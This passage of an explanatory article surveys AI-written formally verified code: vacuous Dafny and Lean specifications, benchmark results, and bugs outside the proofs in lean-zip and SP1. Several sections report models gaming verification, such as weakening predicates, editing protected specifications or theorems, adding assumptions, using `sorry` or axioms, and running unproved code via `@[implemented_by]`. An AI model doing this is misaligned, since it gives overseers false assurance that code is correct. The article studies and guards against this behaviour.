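Suppose the model deletes the `ensures` line instead. Dafny still proves every condition the program generates, including that the loop ends and that `s` never becomes negative, and it accepts the program. But without a postcondition, none of these conditions concerns the sum, so Dafny would also accept a method that just returns 0.

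As with Liquid Haskell, the verifier's verdict also depends on the translation into formulas, the solver and the compiler. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) presents what appear to be the first verification condition generator and compiler for Dafny that have been proved correct.

### Three questions about a verified program

Researchers often summarise a system that generates verified code by the share of programs that the verifier accepts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this number hides important differences, and they ask three separate questions:

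- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does a postcondition refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

One of their examples is a method that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose that a model writes the specification in one file and the code in another, roughly like this:

```
// specification
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
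  r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
}

// code
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{ r := 0; }
```

A predicate is a named condition. This one correctly requires that the result be in the list and that no element be larger than the result. But the method never uses the predicate, so Dafny accepts the method even though it always returns 0.

If somebody adds `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)` to the method, Dafny rejects it. The model can then correct the code, or it can weaken the predicate:

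```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }
```

Dafny accepts the method again. The postcondition now refers to the specification predicate, but that predicate requires only a non-negative number. The method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] and satisfies it. The weakened predicate is also too strict for some lists. The largest number in [−3, −1] is −1, which the predicate forbids, so Dafny would reject a correct method.

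Vempaty and colleagues wrote an automatic check that requires at least one `ensures` clause to name a predicate or function from the specification file. It reads the code without running the solver and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. As they point out, the check is purely syntactic. It rejects a method whose `ensures` clause directly contains the full condition for a maximum, and it also accepts a method that refers to a predicate defined as `true`. It works only for systems that keep specifications and code separate.

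### Accepted programs without postconditions

Vempaty and colleagues first applied the check to a system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*. In that system, a user describes a task to a chatbot in English. The model writes Dafny code out of the user's sight and revises it until the verifier accepts it, and the user receives the compiled Python. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem in three collections of Python tasks:

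| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely reason is the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original paper. The prompt's worked example contains a method without a postcondition and a main program that lists the user's test cases as `expect` statements. Dafny checks an `expect` statement only when the program runs, and assumes it is true during verification. For most of these programs, Dafny therefore proved that the code terminates and avoids errors such as reading outside a list, but not that it returns the right answer.

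Vempaty and colleagues blame this on the metric rather than the system, which was not set up to prove postconditions on these tasks. Readers could easily assume it was, because the main example in Li and colleagues' paper has a postcondition that fully determines the result.

Still, 92.6% of attempts passed the standard HumanEval tests, and 77.4% passed HumanEval+, which adds more tests to the same problems. At least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs therefore failed a test. Some of them may contain no error in the algorithm. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, about half of such failures had other causes, such as ambiguous task descriptions and data types that did not match ordinary Python.

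On HumanEval, 80.2% of programs with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of programs without one. Only 86 of the HumanEval programs had a postcondition, and the model may have written them mainly for harder problems, so the difference doesn't show that writing postconditions makes code worse.

### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

The second experiment tested whether requiring a reference to the specification is enough. Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, in which separate agents write the specification, the code and the proof. VCG counts a component as verified only if it passes the reference check. The researchers had it produce Rust because, in that setup, Dafny could verify every component and no unverified code was needed to connect them.

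They used two sets of problems: MBPP-Rust, which consists of short programming tasks, and the LeetCode part of *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of harder problems from programming contests. They then ran the fully verified programs on tests that the system had not seen:

| | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
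| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

So between one in nine and one in seven verified programs gave a wrong answer or otherwise failed. Vempaty and colleagues did not trace individual failures. A weak specification is the most obvious cause, but the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code connecting the program to the tests, or the tests themselves could also be at fault. Both experiments used only Claude Opus 4.7, so other models might produce different rates.

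A program can also pass every test even though its specification is poor. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification. These checks are strict because they require both a good postcondition and a precondition equivalent to the reference one. Even so, the result means that testing the code reveals little about what the proof covers.

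In an example from Xie and colleagues, models had to write a program that takes a sorted list and a target number and returns the first and last positions of the target, or −1 twice if it is absent. They had to write the specification, code and proof for Verus, a verifier for Rust that, like Dafny, relies on an SMT solver. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search, but its only postcondition was that the result has two elements. Verus therefore accepted the program without proving that the positions were correct, and the program passed all the tests. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification, but Verus rejected its proof. A benchmark that counted only verified programs that pass the tests would count Opus's program but not GPT-5.5's.

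### Running a postcondition against wrong answers

Xie and colleagues detect weak postconditions with a tool called Post2Exe. It translates a postcondition into a program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns true or false. The tool then runs this program on correct and incorrect outputs. Applied to the two conditions for a maximum, the method would give these results:

| Input | Proposed output | `r >= 0` | In the list, and none larger |
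|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 7] | 7 (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| [5, 3, 7] | 0 (wrong) | accepts | rejects |
| [−3, −1] | −1 (correct) | rejects | accepts |

The correct outputs come from a solution that the contest website has accepted. To get plausible wrong outputs, the researchers had a language model write five subtly faulty versions of each solution and used a tool to create others through small changes, such as swapping operators. They also altered correct outputs directly, for instance by adding 1 or reversing a list. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs.

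A coding agent had written most of the benchmark's own specifications and experts had reviewed them, but Post2Exe found that 60 of the 854 postconditions it could translate accepted wrong answers. For the search problem, the original postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8. Across all their checks, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of 1,006 specifications, or 13.1%.

Post2Exe could not translate the other 152 postconditions, for reasons such as a "for all" over an unlimited range. Experts reviewed these by hand and found 13 more that were incomplete. Harder problems tend to need postconditions that the tool cannot translate more often. On LeetCode, it failed on 5.3% of postconditions for easy problems and 18.0% for hard ones.

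One faulty specification was for the problem of finding how many burgers of two kinds use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices. The program should return two numbers, or an empty list if there is no solution. The specification required that a solution exist if the result has two entries. It did not require the result to have two entries if a solution exists, so a program could return an empty list every time and still pass the verifier. The reviewers replaced "if" with "if and only if".

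Outside a benchmark, there is usually no trusted solution to provide the correct outputs, so somebody has to supply them. A few examples may be enough to show that a condition like `r >= 0` is too weak, but testing thousands of wrong outputs can still miss a subtler gap if the condition rejects all of them.

Simpler checks catch the crudest cases. According to Vempaty and colleagues, *AxDafny* rejects programs that have missing or trivially true postconditions, or that skip a proof using Dafny features such as the `{:axiom}` annotation. It also uses a language model to look for other kinds of cheating.

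A guardrail must also keep the model from editing the specification. In one of VeriContest's tasks, models received a finished specification and code and had to add only the proof. In 36% of GPT-5.5's failures on this task, and 29% of Opus 4.7's, the model had changed the specification or the code. The benchmark detects these changes and rejects the answer.

### Specifications that users can read

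Post2Exe compares a specification with known answers, but only the user knows what the request meant. A user who cannot read Dafny needs to see the specification in another form, so Li and colleagues have the model describe it in English. To check the description, they have a model write a second Dafny program from the description alone, and a model then judges whether the two programs are equivalent.

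In their demonstration, the user asks for a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three, but mistypes n − 3 as n − 4 in the formula. For n = 3, the formula then refers to position −1, which doesn't exist. The model apparently repaired this by inventing a starting value for position 3, and Dafny accepted the result. The English summary mentioned the extra value, and the user noticed the typo. The verifier could not have found the typo, because the invented sequence is well defined.

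An English summary can itself be wrong or vague. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, instead designed a formal language that reads almost like English. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. A request to copy certain files from a remote machine to the controlling one becomes:

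```
copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup
```

The user confirms that this line is what they meant, and Astrogator checks the generated program against it. A hand-built database supplies technical details the user may not know, such as the names of software packages on different operating systems.

The researchers had six language models write 1,260 programs for 21 tasks and determined by testing, and in a few cases by hand, that 334 were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (82.9%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92.4%). Of the programs it accepted, 79.8% were correct, compared with 26.5% of all the programs the models wrote.

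Most of the 70 wrong programs that Astrogator accepted would have worked under some extra assumption. Of these, 49 came from a single task, copying a file from one place to another on the remote machine. The programs copied the file from the controlling machine, which gives the right result only if an identical file is there. Astrogator lists such assumptions so that a user can reject them, but nobody did so in the experiment. Seven other programs did more than the user had asked, such as restarting a computer every time instead of only when necessary.

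These rates depend on specifications that the researchers wrote by hand. The researchers did not test whether a language model can write such specifications reliably or whether ordinary users notice mistakes in them. Councilman and colleagues also consider the approach better suited to specialised languages than to general ones like Python, because a narrow field has a limited set of concepts for the readable language to cover.

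### Cheap proofs and the work that remains

In the VeriContest experiments, proofs seemed to be the hardest part to write. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of problems on its first attempt and an acceptable specification for 57.2%, but completed the proof for only 13.8% when given both the specification and the code. By October 2026, writing proofs was largely no longer an obstacle. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated an earlier version of the benchmark into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 prove all 1,325 theorems for its 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof.

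Opus 5.5 had an advantage over GPT-5.5 because it could submit each proof up to 40 times and use Lean's error messages in between. But when the researchers repeated the original Verus task with up to ten attempts, the result was similar, and Opus 5.5 solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. In all these tests, the model received a specification that experts had already reviewed. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well the results will carry over to their customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

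Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to deciding what to prove and about which model of the program. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this view. They were responding to a widely shared September 2026 post by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave over time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous operations run.

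Tolmach and Klaus accept that these bugs are real but deny that such an exercise shows the rest of the code is correct. Dafny verifies the program it later compiles, whereas a language model that reads TypeScript and writes Lean or TLA+ produces a separate description, which may leave out an error path or simplify how the parts interact. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

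The theorem can also be vacuous, as Dafny postconditions can be. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which a model had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 · 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem never applies and Lean accepts a proof of it. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. Asking a second model to review specifications helps only partly, since such reviewers missed a quarter of the faults in a study of Verus.

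Descriptions of system behaviour can be vacuous too. In *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026) describe three computers that elect a leader and must never have two leaders at once. If a typo in the description prevents anything from happening, there are never two leaders, so the check succeeds. It fails only if somebody also requires the computers to eventually elect a leader. Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a tool can verify a property only if somebody has stated it.

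Formalizing code is still an effective way to find bugs, because a reported bug is much easier to confirm than a claim of correctness. If the formal description of the code is wrong, a reported bug may not exist, but a programmer can check by reading or running the real code. A proof based on the same wrong description can succeed without exposing the error. Fixing 16 sets of bugs therefore improved the SDK whether or not Claude's description of it was accurate, but that number doesn't indicate how many bugs remain, including in code that no proof covers.

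Tolmach and Klaus suggest an easy way to test the description itself. If the description can run as a program, a tool can give it and the real code the same generated inputs and compare the results. This does not prove that the two are equivalent, but each difference points to an error in one of them.

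## Code written together with its proof in Lean and Rocq

In Lean and Rocq, people write programs and the theorems about them in the same language. A proof is therefore about the code itself, not a separate description that could leave out part of it. To produce verified code in either language, a language model must write a specification, a program, and a proof that the kernel accepts.

An earlier Haskell example was meant to return the larger of two numbers but had its comparison reversed. Here is a correct version in Lean, with all three parts:

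```
-- specification
def LargerSpec (f : Int → Int → Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y, x ≤ f x y ∧ y ≤ f x y ∧ (f x y = x ∨ f x y = y)

-- program
def larger (x y : Int) : Int :=
  if x ≤ y then y else x

-- proof
theorem larger_correct : LargerSpec larger := by
  intro x y
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

`Prop` is the type of mathematical statements. The specification takes any function `f` on two integers and requires its result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. For each pair of inputs, only one number meets these conditions. Without the last condition, a function that adds the absolute values of the two inputs would also pass.

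The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that build a proof. `intro` takes two arbitrary integers, `unfold` replaces `larger` with its definition, and `split` separates the two branches of the `if`. In each branch, `omega`, an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic, finishes the proof. The tactics produce a proof object, which the kernel then checks.

### Open goals and error messages

Suppose the model swaps the branches and writes `if x ≤ y then x else y`. Now `omega` fails. If the agent asks Lean for the state of the proof just before that step, it gets roughly this for the first branch:

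```
x y : Int
h : x ≤ y
⊢ x ≤ x ∧ y ≤ x ∧ (x = x ∨ x = y)
```

The lines above the symbol `⊢` are the available facts, and the last line is the open goal, the statement still to prove. This goal requires y ≤ x, which does not follow from x ≤ y, so the agent can tell that the program is wrong. In other cases the goal is true but the tactic is too weak to prove it, so the agent has to try another tactic or first prove a lemma, a smaller theorem that helps prove the main one.

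*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post from the formal methods company Galois, describes how the coding agent Claude Code writes proofs in Lean. The agent builds the project, reads the errors, works out a likely cause, edits the file and builds again. Lean's strictness makes it hard for people to use, but it also gives an agent detailed feedback. Claude Code became noticeably better at proofs once it had a tool for inspecting open goals.

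An agent can also remove the errors without proving anything. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a proof, with only a warning. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. A guardrail therefore has to fix the theorem's statement in advance and reject `sorry` and unapproved axioms, as the comparator tool described earlier does.

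### Proof scores on VERINA

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, collected 189 programming tasks in Lean and scored the code, specification and proof separately. They adapted 108 tasks from Dafny programs and 81 from students' coursework. One task is to remove the element at position k from an array. The precondition is that k is smaller than the array's length, and the postcondition has three parts:

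- The result is one element shorter.
- The elements before position k stay the same.
- The later elements each move forward by one place.

For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The benchmark also includes wrong answers to test whether a model's specification is strict enough. The answer [1, 2, 4] violates only the first part of the postcondition, [2, 2, 4, 5] only the second, and [1, 2, 4, 4] only the third, so a specification that omits one part accepts one of these answers. Tests also score the code, and Lean checks the proofs.

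In *VERINA*'s first experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini did best of nine models. With one attempt per task, it wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks, a good specification for 51.0% and a complete proof for 3.6%. Up to 64 rounds of revision using Lean's error messages raised the proof rate to 22.2%. In the later conference version, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 72.6% for code, 52.3% for specifications and 4.9% for proofs.

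*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system named EasyProver had settled all 189 proof tasks by October 2026. Settling a task means proving either the theorem or its negation, since a benchmark can contain false statements. The system receives the program and specification, so this score does not measure how well it writes them.

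EasyProver runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without extra training. The main agent hands lemmas or alternative strategies to other agents, each with its own copy of the project. An agent may fail dozens of times but return only the finished lemma, which keeps the failures out of the main agent's limited context. The hardest proofs across several benchmarks took more than 300 agents. The researchers did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from this arrangement and how much from the model.

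Ganguly and colleagues then created harder tasks. One agent wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote theorems about the result. Proofs of these theorems must handle details that a function written directly in Lean can avoid. For instance, adding two machine integers can overflow, so the proof must show that the sum stays within range. With 30 minutes per theorem, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%). The rate was 66.7% for easy puzzles and 37.6% for hard ones.

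A model wrote the theorems in the new test, so some of the unproved ones may be false. Others may just need more than half an hour to prove. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the VeriContest experiment described earlier, in which experts had reviewed the specifications and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem.

### How CLEVER judges a specification

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short problems, adapted from HumanEval, that tests whether a model can go from an English description to a proved program. The model first writes a specification without seeing the human-written one, then has to prove the two equivalent. Next, it has to write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem.

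Sosso and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed up to an hour per attempt. They tried several prompts and counted a specification or a whole task as a success if it succeeded under any of them:

| Stage | Success | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 159 of 161 (98.8%) | Reviewers consider it a valid reading of the description |
| Specification, CLEVER's own test | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | Claude proves it equivalent to a sound human-written one |
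| Program and proof | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | The program meets a sound human-written specification |
| Complete task | 154 of 157 (98.1%) | The program meets Claude's own specification |

The rate is higher for complete tasks than for programs and proofs because, in complete tasks, Claude had to meet its own specification instead of the human-written one. The 157 tasks exclude four with faults that no solution could repair, including one that would require a proof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem.

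The denominators of 80 reflect a surprising finding, that about half of the human-written specifications were faulty. Claude flagged the faults and gave reasons or counterexamples, the researchers checked them by hand, and CLEVER's creators later accepted the verdicts. A common fault was to write "and" where the author meant "if":

```
intended:   valid input  →  correct result
written:    valid input  ∧  correct result
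```

For an invalid input, the second formula is false whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it.

The proof stage exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. Claude could see the human-written specification while it wrote the program, and in 34 cases it produced a program that met a faulty one. Comparing two independently written specifications found more errors, but that test has its own weakness. CLEVER's equivalence theorem has this form, where P and Q are the two specifications:

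```
for every program f:
    (P holds of f on every input)  ↔  (Q holds of f on every input)
```

If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so the theorem is true even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two such equivalences.

A revised version of the paper uses stricter criteria. Claude completed 151 of the 157 tasks (96.2%) when its own specification also had to be valid, but at most 59 of 161 under CLEVER's official rules, which require equivalence to the human-written specification. Most of that difference comes from faulty reference specifications and ambiguous task descriptions. Claude's high rates therefore depend on people judging its specifications to be valid, which Lean cannot check.

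### From Python files to whole repositories

Models did much worse when they had to choose which theorems to prove about existing code. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a Python file and had them write a Lean version with tests, theorems and proofs. The benchmark has 884 tasks, and the main experiment covered 176 Lean files. Lean accepted every file produced by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. But the agents were allowed to leave out proofs by writing `sorry`, and on average Codex proved only 23.7% of the theorems it stated in a file and Claude Code 11.4%.

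The theorems also differed from those that people had chosen for the same programs. A language model rated how closely they matched on a scale from 0 to 1, and both agents averaged about 0.10. This rating is a rough guide, because nobody calibrated this judge against human ratings, and a theorem that differs from the reference can still be true and useful. The reference files had complete proofs for only about 57% of their theorems.

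Even a perfect score would not mean the Python program is verified, because the proofs are about the Lean version and nothing in the benchmark proves that the two versions behave the same way.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger projects, using 43 Lean repositories with 2,705 specifications that people had written or reviewed. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications while also writing the code, but completed only 27 repositories within the 90-minute limit. The unproved specifications often depended on shared facts about the whole project, and the agent had not built up the lemmas needed to prove those facts.

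In a few repositories, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify. The proofs were valid because the specifications set no speed requirement. Other shortcuts were cheating, and the grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unfinished specifications for that reason. One trick the grader checks for uses Lean's `@[implemented_by]` annotation, which makes the compiled program run a different function from the one in the proofs. Programmers use it to speed up code, but a model could use it to run code that its proofs don't cover.

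### A processor interpreter with a proved core

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent build a complete interpreter for RV32I, a program that carries out RV32I instructions in software. RV32I is the basic 32-bit version of RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor understands. Fang and Xiong gave the agent the manual's descriptions of 47 instructions, and from then on nobody reviewed or edited the code, specifications or proofs until the interpreter was finished.

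Functions in Rocq are pure, so they cannot read a file or print to the screen. The agent therefore first planned to put as much of the program as possible into pure modules and leave such effects to ordinary C++. An interpreter suits this division well because each instruction is a pure function from one state of the simulated processor to the next. The state consists of the processor's registers (small storage slots), its memory and a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction.

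The instruction JALR, for example, jumps to an address and saves the place to return to. It adds a fixed offset to the number in register `rs1`, sets the last bit of the sum to zero, and jumps there. It also stores the address of the following instruction in register `rd`. A simplified version of the agent's function, with one of its theorems, looks like this:

```
Definition exec_JALR s rd rs1 offset :=
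  let return_to := wrap32 (pc s + 4) in
  let target    := clear_last_bit (read s rs1 + extend offset) in
  set_pc (write s rd return_to) target.
```

Lemma JALR_even : forall s rd rs1 offset,
  pc (exec_JALR s rd rs1 offset) mod 2 = 0.
```

`JALR_even` guarantees only that the target address is even, so an incorrect jump can still satisfy it. Suppose `rd` and `rs1` are the same register, and the code stores the return address before it reads `rs1`. It then adds the offset to the return address instead of the register's original value. The result is still even, so the theorem holds. The plan also required a theorem that fixes the exact target, which excludes this bug, and others to ensure that JALR saves the right return address and leaves everything else unchanged.

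When Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the error and the open goal, and revised either the proof or the function. It then combined the instructions into one function and proved properties of that function, for example that register 0 always contains zero.

The last step was extraction, in which a tool discards the proofs and translates the functions into an ordinary programming language, here C++. The finished project had these parts:

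| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Types and functions in Rocq | 937 |
| Properties and proofs in Rocq | 922 |
| C++ extracted from Rocq | 2,848 |
| C++ written without proof | 88 |

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, finished within 30 minutes and used about 21 million tokens. The interpreter passed all 265 tests that the model wrote for it. Fang and Xiong also fuzzed the interpreter, running it on generated inputs to look for crashes. They found no crashes or hangs in 98.2 million runs over 12 hours.

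Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny. After 30 minutes the agent had written 2,070 lines without completing the verification. When Dafny's solver timed out, it gave no useful information about the cause, so the agent kept trying different conditions. In Rocq, the open goals showed the agent what remained to prove. They conclude that Rocq is better suited to agents, but they report only one run with each tool.

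*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), however, reports that models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny and 27% in Lean.

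## A proved compression library and the bugs outside its proof

Fuzzing found no crashes in the RV32I interpreter, but it found two bugs in lean-zip, a compression library that AI wrote and proved in Lean. Both bugs were outside what Lean had checked. One was in a part of the library that had no theorems, and the other was in the runtime system that every compiled Lean program uses.

The library reimplements zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, set up the project in early 2026. According to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, Claude had no special training in theorem proving. It first wrote a readable Lean version of the format, checked it against zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved the main properties. A faster version, with a proof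 that it is equivalent, was still in progress when de Moura wrote the essay. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the conversion took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof.

### A theorem about every input

The compression method, DEFLATE, replaces repeated stretches of data with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes. It can store `abcabcabc` as `abc` followed by an instruction to go back 3 bytes and copy 6. Only 3 of those 6 bytes exist when the copying starts, so a decompressor that fetches all 6 at once returns the wrong data. The main theorem excludes every mistake of this kind:

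```
for every byte array d and every compression level ℓ:

    size(d) < 2^30   ⇒   decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)
```

In words, if the data is smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. The `ok` means the decompressor returns data rather than an error. The level is a one-byte setting that trades speed against size, and the theorem covers all 256 values, although zlib defines only levels 0 to 9. Claude proved similar theorems for raw DEFLATE data and the gzip format.

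The one-gigabyte limit has nothing to do with compression. It bounds the "fuel", a counter that guarantees that a recursive function stops, and Claude chose a bound large enough to finish the proof. De Moura expected such leftovers to disappear. By June 2026, a presentation on the Lean (2026) website showed a version in which the caller chooses the limit m:

```
    size(d) ≤ m   ⇒   decompress(compress(d, ℓ), m) = ok(d)
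```

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy both versions of the theorem, so neither version implies that the compressed data is smaller or in the zlib format. If the compressor and decompressor implement the format incorrectly in the same way, the round trip still works, but other programs can't read the files. The evidence for compatibility comes from zlib's test suite.

The theorems also apply only to data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. They don't cover damaged or malicious files, speed, memory use or the runtime system.

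### 105 million runs

In April 2026, Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack the library (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). Gopinathan first removed the theorems, documentation and optional links to the original C library. An agent that knew the code was verified might have given up early.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against compression, decompression and the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives. It also wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. Memory-checking tools such as AddressSanitizer checked the program for accesses outside its reserved memory, which do not always cause a crash.

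After 105,823,818 runs, four inputs had caused crashes. In those runs, the C code that Lean generates from lean-zip had no memory errors, such as reading or writing outside an array or using memory after releasing it.

It is unclear how much of this result is due to the proofs. Lean requires either a proof or a run-time check that an array index is valid, so ordinary Lean code cannot read outside an array even if nobody proves a theorem about it. The archive code had no theorems, and it had no memory errors of its own. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, credited Lean's types and its rules on recursion. Gopinathan did not run the same test on an unproved Lean program or on the original zlib, either of which would have helped separate the effect of the language from that of the theorems.

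### Two bugs from one unchecked number

A ZIP archive lists the compressed size of each file it contains. When lean-zip unpacks an archive, it reads this number and requests that many bytes of memory from the runtime, without checking that the archive is that large. A 156-byte archive can list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), which makes the program crash. Someone who can send archives to a server that uses lean-zip can therefore cause a denial of service. The standard `unzip` program checks the listed size first.

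The archive code assumed that the archive described its contents accurately. Nobody had written a theorem that would have exposed this assumption. The round-trip theorem starts from a byte array already in memory, so it does not apply to the step that reads a file.

A still larger number triggers the second bug, in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. The runtime stores 24 bytes of its own data with each byte array, so for an array of n bytes it reserves 24 + n. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around when it reaches 2^64:

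```
n      = 2^64 − 1
24 + n = 2^64 + 23,  which the computer stores as 23
```

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads up to n bytes into them, so the file's contents overwrite neighbouring memory. Attackers can sometimes use such a heap buffer overflow to take control of a program. When Gopinathan published, the flaw was in every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

In a Lean proof, a byte array can have any length and memory never runs out. The proofs assume that the runtime matches this model, but it did not for very large arrays. Liquid Haskell has the same kind of gap between its unbounded integers and the real `Int`, but here the faulty addition was in the runtime, not the program.

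A single size check in the archive code would have stopped the hostile archive from reaching either bug, but other Lean programs could still have triggered the runtime flaw. Gopinathan compares the outcome to an earlier study of CompCert, a C compiler with a proved core. Random testing in that study found bugs in the unproved front end but none in the proved optimisation passes.

### The argument over the headline

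Some readers objected online that Gopinathan's title implied a proof had failed, when every statement that Lean had checked was still true. They thought an article about formal verification should be more precise about what had gone wrong. Gopinathan replied that the post was about real bugs in a verified compression tool and that the text located them correctly. People who use lean-zip run the whole program, including the archive code and the runtime.

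The critics are right that the first half of the title overstates the theorems, since Lean had proved properties of some functions and not that "this program" was correct. The post also blurs this difference by describing the code given to the agent as purely verified, though it later reports that the archive module never had a theorem. Gopinathan is right about users, however. If a specialist can make this mistake, an ordinary user who sees the word "verified" on a library will probably assume that the proof covers everything.

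### Listing what a proof takes on trust

A project can reduce this confusion by publishing what its proofs assume. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) does this for SP1 Hypercube, a system that runs RISC-V programs and produces cryptographic evidence that they ran correctly. The system encodes each instruction as a set of equations. Its Lean proofs show that any numbers satisfying the equations describe a correct step, according to a formal model of the processor.

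Gunton's list of trusted parts applies to lean-zip as well, with some differences:

| What has to be right | SP1 Hypercube | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker | Lean's kernel | Lean's kernel |
| The theorem, with its conditions and axioms | One theorem per instruction, plus four axioms | The round trip, within a size limit |
| Translation into Lean | Tools translate the equations from Rust, and the processor model from its own language | None, because the code is in Lean |
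| Running the program | Not relevant, because the proved code does not run in Lean | Lean's compiler, a C compiler and the C++ runtime |

The runtime overflow falls in the last row. The archive bug doesn't fit any row, because no proof covered the archive code.

SP1 also had a bug that its proofs did not cover. The bug was in its handling of JALR, the jump instruction from the interpreter example, which adds an offset to a register and sets the last bit of the sum to zero. SP1 did not set that bit to zero and required the sum to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 101, a real processor jumps to address 100, but SP1's equations have no solution, so it cannot produce evidence for a legal run.

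The theorem for this instruction, `JALR_correct`, assumes that the sum is a multiple of 4, in which case clearing the last bit changes nothing. The proofs also show only that a solution to the equations describes a correct step, not that every correct step has a solution. The companies' announcement had nevertheless described the "correctness" of the whole core.

A standard set of RISC-V tests exposed the bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, and the only other failure came from an instruction it had never implemented. Gunton thinks the practical impact may be small, because compilers almost never produce such jumps.

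Other projects rely on different tools to produce the executable. SampCert, a library of random-number samplers for protecting private data, uses a custom tool to turn its Lean code into the program that Amazon runs, so users must trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler. *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL* (Carlsson and Rönning, 2022) addressed a problem similar to lean-zip's before models could write such proofs. Carlsson and Rönning used the proof assistant HOL4 and produced the executable with CakeML, a compiler that is itself proved correct.

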